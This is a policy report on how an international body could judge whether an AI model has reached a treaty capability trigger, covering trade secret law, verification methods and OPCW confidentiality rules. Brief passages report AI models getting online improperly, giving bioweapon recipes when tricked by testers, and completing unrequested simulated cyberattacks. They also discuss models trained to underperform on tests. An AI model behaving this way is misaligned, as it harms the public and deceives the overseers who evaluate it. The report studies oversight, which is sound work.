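# Trade secrets of AI developers as evidence in international findings of AI capability

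## What a capability finding is and what evidence it needs from developers

A capability finding is a formal conclusion by an international body that an AI model has or has not reached a capability named in an agreement between states. Such findings would matter most under an agreement that stops AI training at some level of ability, because someone would have to decide whether a particular model had reached that level. The company that trained the model would hold most of the evidence, and much of it would be valuable to the company because its competitors lack it. The international body would have to use the evidence without revealing it to those competitors, and states would have to trust the body's conclusion after seeing only part of the evidence for it.

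As of late November 2026, no organisation is publicly known to have the power to issue capability findings. Here, "finding body" means a hypothetical organisation that would gather the evidence and issue the findings. The closest existing models are the chemical weapons and nuclear material inspectorates, which routinely enter private plants and handle company information.

### Models, evaluations and triggers

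A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer is a company or other organisation that trains such models. It does this by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical values, called weights, until the model performs well on very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total amount of calculation this takes. A run can last for months, and the developer saves copies of the model along the way. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Training therefore produces a series of versions, and a finding has to specify which one it is about.

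A capability evaluation tests what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results. The score depends on the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the computing time allowed for each attempt, and the evaluator's skill in drawing out the model's best performance. Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a task can do it, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may only have needed a better set-up or more time.

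A training trigger is the capability level at which an agreement requires training to halt or new conditions to apply. States could instead limit training compute, which is easier to measure. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

### Firm A and Firm B

The example used throughout is invented. Firm A, in State X, is training an unreleased model. Firm B, in State Y, is its rival. Both states have joined an agreement whose training trigger is 80% reliability on a fixed suite of AI research tasks, such as finding the fault in a failed training run or designing and running a small experiment. The finding body asks Firm A for its internal results on the suite, its training compute and a description of its method.

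The internal results are the most direct evidence, but they are Firm A's account of its own model. The other two items help the finding body decide how much to trust that account. If Firm A spent five times as much compute as it did on its previous model and reports no improvement, assessors will want to know why. The description of the method lets them check for two further problems. Firm A may have trained the model on the test tasks, so that a high score reflects memory more than research ability. The training may also have taught the model to do badly on tasks of this kind, and a low score would then not show that the model lacks the ability.

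Firm B would pay well for all three items. The compute figure would help it estimate what it must spend to catch up, the results would show where Firm A is weak, and the description of the method could save it months of failed experiments. Some of this information would legally qualify as a trade secret, which requires that the information is secret, that it has value because it is secret, and that reasonable steps are taken to protect it. The wider term "confidential developer data" covers all of a developer's non-public information about its models, training and tests, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret.

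### Why public products do not settle the question

The finding body could sometimes test the models Firm A sells instead of examining its files. Outsiders learn a good deal about AI models in this way. According to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), US security companies have said that the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, got online when they should not have, or gave recipes for biological weapons when testers tricked them. If Firm A's public model already scored 85% on the suite, its unreleased successor very probably would too, and the finding body would hardly need the files. But if the public model scored 60%, the successor might score 65% or 95%, and an outsider could not find out which by testing what Firm A sells.

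A public product can also differ from the model behind it. The developer may sell a smaller version, limit the computing time spent on each answer, or add filters that block some requests. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a full simulation, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for. No customer could have set up this test, because it required a version of the model that only OpenAI could supply.

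Outsiders can sometimes observe a model's behaviour without being able to explain it. AFP describes an October case in which investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that its own review had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. That may well be true, but the records that would confirm it belong to Tencent, and the investigators had only the traffic. Similarly, estimates from chip purchases or a data centre's electricity use can roughly bound Firm A's training compute but cannot provide a score on the suite.

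Developers also have reasons besides trade secrets to withhold information. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that Chinese laboratories fear revealing things that might damage their reputations abroad. A finding that stops training would give developers in any country a stronger motive than concern for their reputations.

### From threshold to consequence

The negotiating states must first define "80% reliability". Suppose the suite holds 100 tasks and the model attempts each of them ten times. It solves 70 tasks on every attempt and the other 30 on half of its attempts. Its average success rate is 85%, which is above the trigger, but the share of tasks it solves every time is 70%, which is below. The states have to choose between these measures in advance, and in the example they choose the average. They also have to fix the tools, the computing time and the number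 of attempts. One attempt at each of 100 tasks leaves a standard error of up to four percentage points when the true rate is 80% (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), so a score of 82% would be weak evidence that the true rate is above the trigger. Ten attempts at each task reduce the error to about 1.3 points. The states can publish all these rules, but the finding body must keep the tasks themselves secret, even before Firm A has sent it anything, or developers will train their models on them.

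The finding body next needs evidence from Firm A, whose engineers hold the test logs, the compute records and the saved copies of the model. International agreements ordinarily bind states, so the request would probably go to State X, which would need a domestic law that obliges Firm A to answer. Officials of State X might read the material before passing it on, and might withhold some of it for national security reasons. Firm A and State X both have an interest in the result, and both would have handled the evidence before the finding body received it.

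Assessment requires the most detail. Technical staff at the finding body, perhaps with outside specialists, check that Firm A followed the agreed conditions, tested the right version and has logs that support its score. If the documents leave doubt, the assessors will want to run the suite on the model themselves. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for a developer or may hope to. Even an honest assessor who joins Firm B a year later will know what she read about Firm A.

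A chief inspector might issue the finding, or a council of member states might vote on it, without having read the logs. State Y, home to Firm B, would have a seat on such a council, and its delegate would reasonably ask why he should accept a halt, or the absence of one, based on a summary. Each page of reasons that the assessors add makes the finding easier to trust but also reveals more to Firm B. Even a bare "no" reveals that Firm A's best model is below 80%. Disputes over what evaluators may publish about a developer's model arise here too.

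State X must then order Firm A to stop training or impose the new conditions, and show the other states that it has done so. This step requires little of the underlying evidence unless Firm A contests the finding, in which case a reviewing panel has to see what the assessors saw. A wrong "yes" harms Firm A, which has to stop while Firm B carries on, but everyone bears the risk if a wrong "no" lets training continue past the level that the states had agreed to treat as dangerous.

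### What exists in late 2026

None of the arrangements in place in late 2026 is a body that makes capability findings. The closest thing to an understanding between the two leading AI states dates from Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official list of results, which includes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House wording beside the Chinese text. The two are nearly the same, except that the White House version has "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions a capability threshold, evidence from companies or anyone to assess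 that evidence.

China's commerce ministry announced that the first session of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in September under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to a capability finding, but it still falls short of one, because the two governments can explain to each other how they test models without disclosing any results.

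The incident channel would let either side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Bessent's description in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A state would send such a warning after something had gone wrong, while a finding body would examine a model that might have harmed nobody. The channel also lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, and the investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text even defined an "incident".

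Negotiators were to work out those details around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards.

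Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place or what it produced.

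Current politics give little reason to expect an international body that makes capability findings soon. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reports, and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has also said that the United States and China could establish safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), however, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman insists on the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. A reporter at the same briefing mentioned an international AI cooperation organisation that China had recently founded, but the exchange did not cover powers to inspect developers or judge their models.

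Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An external auditor might well read the kind of records that the finding body wants from Firm A. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). State Y would also have no part in it, since the only parties are the US government and the six companies.

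National evaluation institutes have the most relevant practical experience. The AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States test advanced models, and developers have sometimes let them do so before release. Their access has depended largely on voluntary agreements, which a developer can decline to renew. Each institute also answers to a single government. If State X's institute tested Firm A's model and reported a score, State Y would have to trust its rival's civil servants, and the institute might have promised Firm A to keep the evidence confidential.

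## Trade secrets as a separate class of non-public evidence

A promise to keep Firm A's evidence confidential has to specify what it covers. The definition that State X and State Y are most likely to share comes from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 39.2, members must let people and companies prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using their trade secrets without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". To qualify as a trade secret, information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be protected by reasonable steps taken by whoever lawfully controls it. Information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.

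A footnote to the article counts breach of contract and breach of confidence as dishonest practices. It also covers outsiders who acquire a secret knowing that someone obtained it this way, or who are grossly negligent in not knowing. Article 39.3 adds a separate duty for certain test data that companies submit to governments. National trade secret laws differ in some key areas, according to a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) guide. Companies do not have to register a trade secret, so usually nobody examines a claim to one until someone disputes it.

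### Applying the test to developer data

Developers have practical reasons to prefer secrecy to patents. The legal blog Written Description (2025) explained that algorithms, architecture, training data and weights are easy to keep secret. A patent application, by contrast, can become public after 18 months, and the patent's owner would struggle to detect infringement.

Whether an item is secret depends on what other specialists know. Most developers start from published designs for a model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its computing parts. Firm A could not claim the general design, but it could claim the particular choices that make its model cheaper to run. Training data can be secret as a collection even if many of the items in it are public. Weights stay secret while customers can only send the model questions, but not once the developer releases the weights for download.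 Training compute is a borderline case because outsiders can estimate it. A rough figure may be too easy to obtain to qualify as secret, but the exact figure still qualifies. Firm A also has a weaker claim to its scores for a model on sale, which customers can test, than for an unreleased one.

Commercial value is easiest to show for weights, since a rival that had them would have the model. A rival can capture some of that value without the weights through distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly in this way. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* compares R1's reported cost of about $6 million with more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the lower figure covers only the additional training compute, while the higher one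 covers all of development.

Architecture and training data are valuable because they spare a rival failed experiments. The value of a single number is less obvious, but Elon Musk's company xAI argued in court that even the size of its datasets would let competitors work out how much data they lacked, according to a press report that SoylentNews reposted. A compute figure would help Firm B in the same way. Low evaluation scores can also be valuable, because a rival may learn from them which approach to drop. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes knowledge of what does not work among possible trade secrets.

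Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that American courts, in judging whether a firm took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, have looked for confidentiality agreements, physical and digital security, need-to-know limits, staff training and labels on documents. Firm A probably guards its weights far more closely than a compute figure it shares with a cloud provider or a test score shown on slides at staff meetings. If it gave any of these items to the finding body without binding the recipients to confidentiality, a court might later decide that it had not taken reasonable steps.

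Courts have settled little about what information held by AI developers qualifies as a trade secret. In a suit against OpenAI, xAI listed as trade secrets its Grok model's architecture, training processes, safety tuning methods and confidential performance metrics (Tishler, *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, 2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026 because of gaps in xAI's allegations about OpenAI's own conduct (Mondaq, *File First, Pay Later*, 2026). Her ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether those items are trade secrets.

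### How trade secrets differ from other protected information

Firm A's files may also contain other kinds of protected information. A state secret is information that a government restricts by law for reasons of national security or national interest. Hazardous information is information that would help someone cause serious harm, whoever owns it. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a private address that Firm A's web crawler copied into the training data.

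| | Trade secret | State secret | Hazardous information | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The developer | The government controls it, whoever produced it | Anyone or no one; it may already be in a library | The developer holds it, but the person described has rights over it |
| Who is hurt by a leak? | The developer and its investors | The state and its population | Potential victims in any country | The person described |
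| Who gains? | Rival developers | Rival states | Anyone who wants to cause harm | Fraudsters, stalkers, data brokers |
| Who can consent to release? | The developer | The government | No one can consent for all the potential victims | The person described |
| How fast does it lose value? | Often within months or a few years | Sometimes only after decades | Only as defences improve | Sometimes never in the person's lifetime |
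| Can money repair the harm? | In part | Rarely | Not for deaths | In part |

Trade secrets are the easiest of the four classes to negotiate over because their owner can consent to disclosure. Firm A can license a secret, publish it, or let the finding body release only part of it. Its consent is not enough, however, if State X has also restricted the information. European data protection law can also limit a developer's control. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and they keep that right even when a company invokes trade secrecy, as Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* notes.

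Because trade secrets lose value over time, the finding body could also publish some of its reasons after a delay. Suppose Firm B would have discovered Firm A's training method on its own in nine months. A leak today would save Firm B nine months of work, but a leak eight months from now would save it only one. Delay would do much less to make a pathogen recipe safe to publish.

Compensation is harder to obtain than the table may suggest. WTO members must give their courts the power to award adequate damages against anyone who infringes knowingly or with reasonable grounds to know. But the owner has to prove the infringement, and in older cases outsiders could often see the proof. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a suit in which a competitor's software contained the same bugs as the original. A rival's model would seldom show so clearly that it was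 trained with a stolen method, and even its developers cannot fully explain how it works.

xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had presented Grok 4 training techniques to OpenAI during a recruiting talk. Judge Lin held that merely receiving a secret in this way is not misappropriation under American federal law. So if an assessor volunteered Firm A's method to Firm B, and Firm A could not prove that Firm B had used it, Firm A might have a claim only against the assessor, who could not pay for the loss.

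### What each kind of data proves and what could replace it

Because compensation is so uncertain, the finding body has good reason to collect only what it needs. Several proposals would let it check a claim without taking the underlying file away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside chips that run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's sensitive data. A verifier could also re-run part of a declared training job in a data centre that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds power meters and other external sensors, which could help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. The table applies these ideas and some simpler ones to Firm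 A.

| Developer data | What it proves about capability | What a rival would gain | Less revealing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Little by itself; it helps assessors interpret the compute figure | A design to copy | Written answers to a few agreed questions about the design |
| Training data | Whether the model practised on the test tasks | Useful sources, filters and proportions | An automated search for the tasks that reports only the number of matches |
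| Training method | Whether training could have taught the model to score low | Months of experiments saved | A partial re-run in a trusted data centre |
| Training compute | Roughly what capability to expect | The cost of catching up | A range, checked against power readings |
| Weights and saved copies | The most, since assessors can run the tests themselves | The model itself | A test inside a protected environment that releases only the score |
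| Internal evaluation results | The score under the developer's own conditions | The developer's position and weak points | A statement that the score is above or below 80%, with its margin of error |
| Test logs | Whether the score is genuine and the model seemed to be trying | The tools and instructions that bring out its best work | A random sample that assessors read on site |

The search of the training data shows why both sides need protection. The finding body has to keep the test tasks secret from Firm A, and Firm A does not want to give the finding body its data. A protected environment could compare the two and release only the number of matches. A count of zero would not rule out training on close paraphrases of the tasks.

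Some of these substitutes are not yet secure against attack by a determined state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judges that protected computing on recent Nvidia chips already works on a limited scale for data of low sensitivity. It expects that a scalable system for the most sensitive computations could take a few years of intense effort. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. This affects the weights most, because they are the best evidence of capability and their loss would do the most damage. Until the technology improves, assessors may have to test the model on Firm A's premises and confirm in some other way that they have the right version.

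### Hard cases

Suppose Firm A discovers a training method that greatly improves its model's research ability but would also help a small group train a model to design pathogens. The method can be both a trade secret and hazardous information. Publishing it would still be dangerous if Firm A waived its commercial protection, and the danger may outlast the method's commercial value. Hattingh, writing about four American state bills on AI transparency, notes that they list trade secrets, public safety, national security and cybersecurity as separate grounds for removing material from a public document. A finding body could similarly label the method as both a trade secret and hazardous information, so that its duty to withhold the dangerous details would continue after Firm A's commercial claim had lapsed.

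A safety result that is only embarrassing is a weaker candidate for trade secret status. Suppose Firm A's model gave dangerous medical advice in 12% of internal tests. Firm A would lose customers if the figure came out, but a rival could use it for little besides advertising. Hattingh describes a trade secret as information that would lose competitive value if a competitor obtained it, and the percentage alone probably fails that test. A lawyer for Firm A could reply that Article 39.2 requires only "commercial value", and that avoiding lost sales is commercially valuable. The analysis of why the model failed is a much stronger candidate, because it could help a rival fix the same fault. The finding body could separate the percentage from the analysis and still agree to keep both confidential while it works.

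The existence of an unreleased model can itself be a trade secret. Hattingh argues that the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a capability could be a trade secret if the developer treats it as one and disclosure would reduce its lead. In October 2026, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple (Berg 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). The filing shows how OpenAI regards such information but does not establish that a court would agree. This kind of secret is short-lived because it ends when the developer announces the model. Until then, the finding body could reveal it through a careless request. If it asks State X for the test results of an unannounced model, every official who handles the letter learns that the model exists.

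Anyone can read the public web pages that Firm A scraped for training data, so Firm A cannot claim the pages themselves as trade secrets. But Article 39.2 protects information that is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". Firm A may therefore be able to claim its selection of pages, the filters it used to discard poor text and the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

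A lawsuit over a California law, Assembly Bill 2013, has already tested how far such claims reach. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering at least 12 topics such as the sources, the number of data points and any cleaning. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's case too abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive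 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). A Ninth Circuit panel also appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

The remaining case is a method that Firm B has already discovered independently. Trade secret law does not give Firm A a monopoly, so Firm B may use what its own engineers worked out. If both firms keep quiet, the method may still be unknown to most of the field, and each can hold it as a trade secret. It is worth less to Firm A, because a leak would now harm Firm A only if it reached a third developer. Proof can be difficult here too. A split Ninth Circuit panel overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies because the trial court had told the jury that the defendant, XP Power, had to prove that the claimed secrets could be discovered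 lawfully, as Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports. A finding body that had inspected both developers might be the only one to know that their methods were the same, and it could not tell either of them without breaking its promise of confidentiality to the other.

### Whether trade secrets need their own rules

The case for separate rules is that trade secrets differ from the other classes of evidence. If the finding body handled Firm A's files as state secrets, it would need State X's permission to release even a page that Firm A was willing to publish. If it handled them as ordinary documents, Firm B could read them. Rules for trade secrets could allow release with the developer's consent, publication after a delay and compensation for a leak. They could also temporarily bar assessors from working for a rival, a precaution that would do little to contain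 hazardous information.

Trade law already treats secrecy as grounds for handling evidence carefully, but not for withholding it. Article 43 of TRIPS requires that courts be able to order a party to produce relevant evidence, under conditions that protect confidential information where appropriate. Commercial courts therefore face a problem similar to the finding body's whenever two competitors sue each other, but the finding body must also satisfy a council of states, which judges usually do not.

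With clear rules, developers also know what to expect. Hattingh draws this point from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case in which the US Supreme Court considered data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to an environmental regulator. The Court held that publishing data the regulator had promised to keep secret would take the company's property and require compensation, but that the regulator could publish data Monsanto submitted after the law changed, without such a promise. In 2002 a lower court went further and protected the ingredients of Philip Morris's cigarettes based on past practice alone. These American constitutional cases would not bind an international body, but they suggest that an agreement should state the limits of confidentiality before developers submit any files, because they may later treat a habit of secrecy as a promise.

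The main objection is that companies apply the label too freely. Hattingh notes that firms have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity figures and the algorithms that American courts use in sentencing. The definition is broad, and often only a court can settle whether an item meets it, so companies have every incentive to claim secrecy before a court has ruled. The four state bills he examined would have let developers remove whatever they thought necessary to protect trade secrets, with no procedure for contesting the decision. *Into Uncharted Waters*, a paper on trade secrets law and AI, adds that TRIPS has no clear framework of exceptions for trade secrets, and argues that current law overprotects source code, algorithms and training data at the expense of health, safety and policymaking.

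The California dispute supports the objection. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that xAI called the required summaries a threat to its business, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. He argues that a company can more easily claim specific working details as trade secrets than general descriptions, which reveal little. Firm A could probably tell the finding body, and even State Y, that it filters its data for quality, without revealing how the filter works.

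Genuine secrets also cause problems. Hattingh gives the example of a new safety test so simple that a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea. The developer might legitimately remove the whole description, leaving readers no way to judge the test. He proposes a public-interest exception for such cases, under which trade secrecy alone could not justify withholding what people need to understand a catastrophic risk. There is precedent in California, which already excludes certain health and safety data from trade secrecy.

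These criticisms mostly concern what the public gets to read. Hattingh himself accepts that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in training data. The criticisms are therefore strong against a rule that lets Firm A decide what assessors see, and weaker against one that controls what assessors do with that information afterwards. They are strong again when the finding body has to explain its finding to State Y, because each excessive trade secret claim removes from the explanation a reason that State Y could have checked.

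Hattingh also proposes a review procedure that a finding body could adapt. The developer submits the passages it wants to withhold and justifies each one, and an official can challenge them. The developer then gets a hearing, where it can suggest another way to provide the information. This would make blanket claims of secrecy harder to sustain, but the developer would have to describe the secret precisely. Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024) identifies this as a recurring difficulty in AI cases. Because a precise description reveals part of the secret, the reviewing official would need to follow the same confidentiality rules as the assessors.

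## How the chemical weapons inspectorate protects company information

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have followed confidentiality rules of this kind since 1997. The OPCW checks whether states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. It inspects private plants because some chemicals with ordinary commercial uses can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and a raw material for mustard gas. A company that makes it may have to admit inspectors from countries with rival manufacturers.

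The treaty's rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex). The Policy on Confidentiality, a longer document that the OPCW (2017) revised in November 2017, turns the Annex into working procedures. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), is mainly responsible for applying both texts. The member states supervise him through a yearly Conference and a smaller Executive Council.

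A process flow diagram shows the order in which materials pass through a chemical plant's vessels and pipes, often with temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Inspectors can use it to look for a branch in the pipes where material could leave unnoticed, but a competitor could use it to copy an efficient process.

### Requesting and marking the diagram

Under the Annex, the OPCW may require only "the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work, and inspectors may ask only for what their mandate requires. They could ask for the diagram to find out whether a reactor has an undeclared outlet, but not to learn why the plant is so efficient. The OPCW and the state can settle many of these questions beforehand in a facility agreement, which sets out what inspectors may see, record and remove at one site. The Annex requires these agreements to cover the areas open to inspectors,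 access to records, sampling and the storage of confidential material on site.

The state can also object during the inspection. It may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, as long as it still demonstrates compliance, and it may point out documents or equipment that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must consider its proposals at any stage. For example, a state might offer a simplified diagram that shows every vessel and pipe but leaves out the temperatures. When one state suspects another of breaking the treaty, it can demand a challenge inspection, where this kind of arrangement is called managed access. Inspectors then work under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or restricted rooms, that still let them determine whether the state broke the treaty.

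If the inspectors do see the diagram, the state decides whether it is confidential. The Director-General can also treat information as confidential on his own judgement, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage the state or the working of the treaty. Under OPCW policy, he must weigh the harm disclosure could do to one company and the advantage it could give another. These factors resemble the "commercial value" part of the TRIPS definition, but nobody has to show that the diagram meets the legal test for a trade secret.

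Confidential information then goes into one of three levels.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the interests of a state, company or person, or to the treaty's effectiveness or credibility | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Unpublished technical information about production; general cost information; inspection reports; facility agreements |
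| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to any of these, including damage to national security or commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; samples and their analysis; detailed customer lists |

The policy does not define "substantial" or "serious", so the examples probably guide most decisions. A general description of how the plant makes thiodiglycol would normally be Protected, while the flow diagram of the same process would be Highly Protected. But the state has the final say over information it provides, and can put its yearly declarations at any of the three levels.

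An inspector who receives sensitive information without a confidentiality marking must treat it as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise, so a diagram is still protected if the plant manager forgets to mark it. When a state sends unmarked documents to headquarters, the Director-General chooses a provisional confidentiality level and promptly consults the state.

The marking lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW cannot lower the classification of a state's information without that state's written consent. A state gains little by setting an end date, so old diagrams are likely to stay secret long after they would be useful to a competitor.

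A document's classification level determines how staff must handle it, while access depends on whether a person needs it for a particular task. Seniority alone gives nobody a right to read anything. The OPCW must log who accesses each confidential item and when. For Highly Protected material, a staff member also needs written permission for the particular case. Copying it normally requires the consent of a second, senior person, and each copy gets a number. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. Files on inspected plants carry codes where practical, so that a stray page does not identify the plant.

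### Using the diagram at the plant

These precautions matter little if the diagram never leaves the plant. In most inspections, the policy allows Highly Protected material like this to be kept and used on site, and the Annex permits the plant to lock it up between visits. Headquarters then has no copy that it must classify or could lose, but the inspectors must still protect what they have read as if it were Highly Protected.

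The inspectors give the state a list and copies of the material they have gathered. Information that the state considers confidential may leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy. The policy presumes that anything not on the list is irrelevant to the inspection, and inspectors must treat it as such.

Inspectors might also see confidential information by chance, such as the recipe for an unrelated product on a whiteboard they pass on the way to the control room. An inspector who sees the recipe must not write it down or pass it on, even to the rest of her team. If the whiteboard appears in an image she took, she must return the image to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision.

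The policy defines information broadly enough to include the dust on a filter or a glove, since a laboratory might be able to identify a catalyst from the residue. Inspectors may therefore have to change their clothes, leave personal items outside or clean their instruments. They can send contaminated equipment to headquarters under a joint seal, or leave detachable parts at the plant. They leave the whole instrument there only as a last resort. The state may not use any of these steps to delay or obstruct the inspection.

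The ban on recording irrelevant information makes verification harder. Inspectors are allowed to record signs of undeclared production, because these bear on compliance, but they have to judge relevance on the spot. Details that look innocent at each of three plants might reveal a pattern when combined, but nobody can combine them if the inspectors didn't record them.

### What a state may not keep secret

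States can mark their own information as confidential, but the OPCW policy forbids them to use this designation to conceal non-compliance. The policy also gives inspectors the final decision on what goes into their preliminary findings. Suppose the flow diagram shows a pipe from the reactor to a tank that the state never declared. The inspectors must consult the state fully, and it can argue that the tank holds cleaning fluid. But if they still consider the tank relevant to the inspection, the state cannot keep it out of the findings. The state can, however, set the level of secrecy, which limits how the OPCW may handle the information.

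This power is limited because it covers only what the inspectors have already gathered. Before they see the diagram, the state can call it sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The state then has to demonstrate compliance another way, and the two sides may disagree about what would be enough. A state with an undeclared tank therefore has good reason to resist showing the diagram, since it would lose the argument about relevance once the inspectors had seen it.

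The inspection report must contain only facts relevant to compliance, so it would probably mention the tank but not the temperatures. If necessary, the Secretariat must also make the report less sensitive before sending it beyond its own staff and the inspected state. For example, it could replace a description of the pipework with a sentence stating whether the equipment matches the declaration.

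### Which governments see the information

Some company information goes to every member state. The Annex requires the OPCW to give states the data they need to be confident that other states are complying, including the yearly declarations and general reports on verification results. States receive this data even if it is Highly Protected. A thiodiglycol plant's flow diagram would not ordinarily be included, but the quantities the company reported for the declaration could be, and they might reach a government whose chemical industry competes with the company.

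For confidential information outside these categories, the Director-General or one senior official must approve each disclosure to another state and confirm that the recipient needs it. The state that the information concerns must also agree. If State Y asked to see the flow diagram of a plant in State X, State Y would probably have to accept the inspectors' conclusion instead.

Governments must protect confidential information they receive from the OPCW at least as well as comparable secrets of their own. If asked, they must tell the OPCW how they handle it and name the people who have it. An OPCW handbook supplement (2008) describes how governments collected documents. An accredited diplomat made an appointment and picked up the papers in a particular room at headquarters, where two staff members checked the diplomat's identity card. Each state received one copy of a confidential document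 for a meeting, and the OPCW asked states not to send classified material by email, post or courier. Once the papers leave headquarters, the OPCW has to rely on the receiving government to protect them.

Releasing information to the public is much harder. The Director-General can publish general information about the treaty's operation, factual information about the OPCW itself, and unclassified information about a state if that state has agreed. Confidential information may go to an outside body if the state consents. Otherwise, the Conference or the Executive Council has to decide, for example when it refers a case to the United Nations Security Council. Even then, the Director-General must seek the state's written consent, which the state may not withhold to avoid its treaty obligations. The 2008 supplement notes that the OPCW does not publish even unclassified information unless the state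 that supplied it consents.

### When someone leaks the diagram

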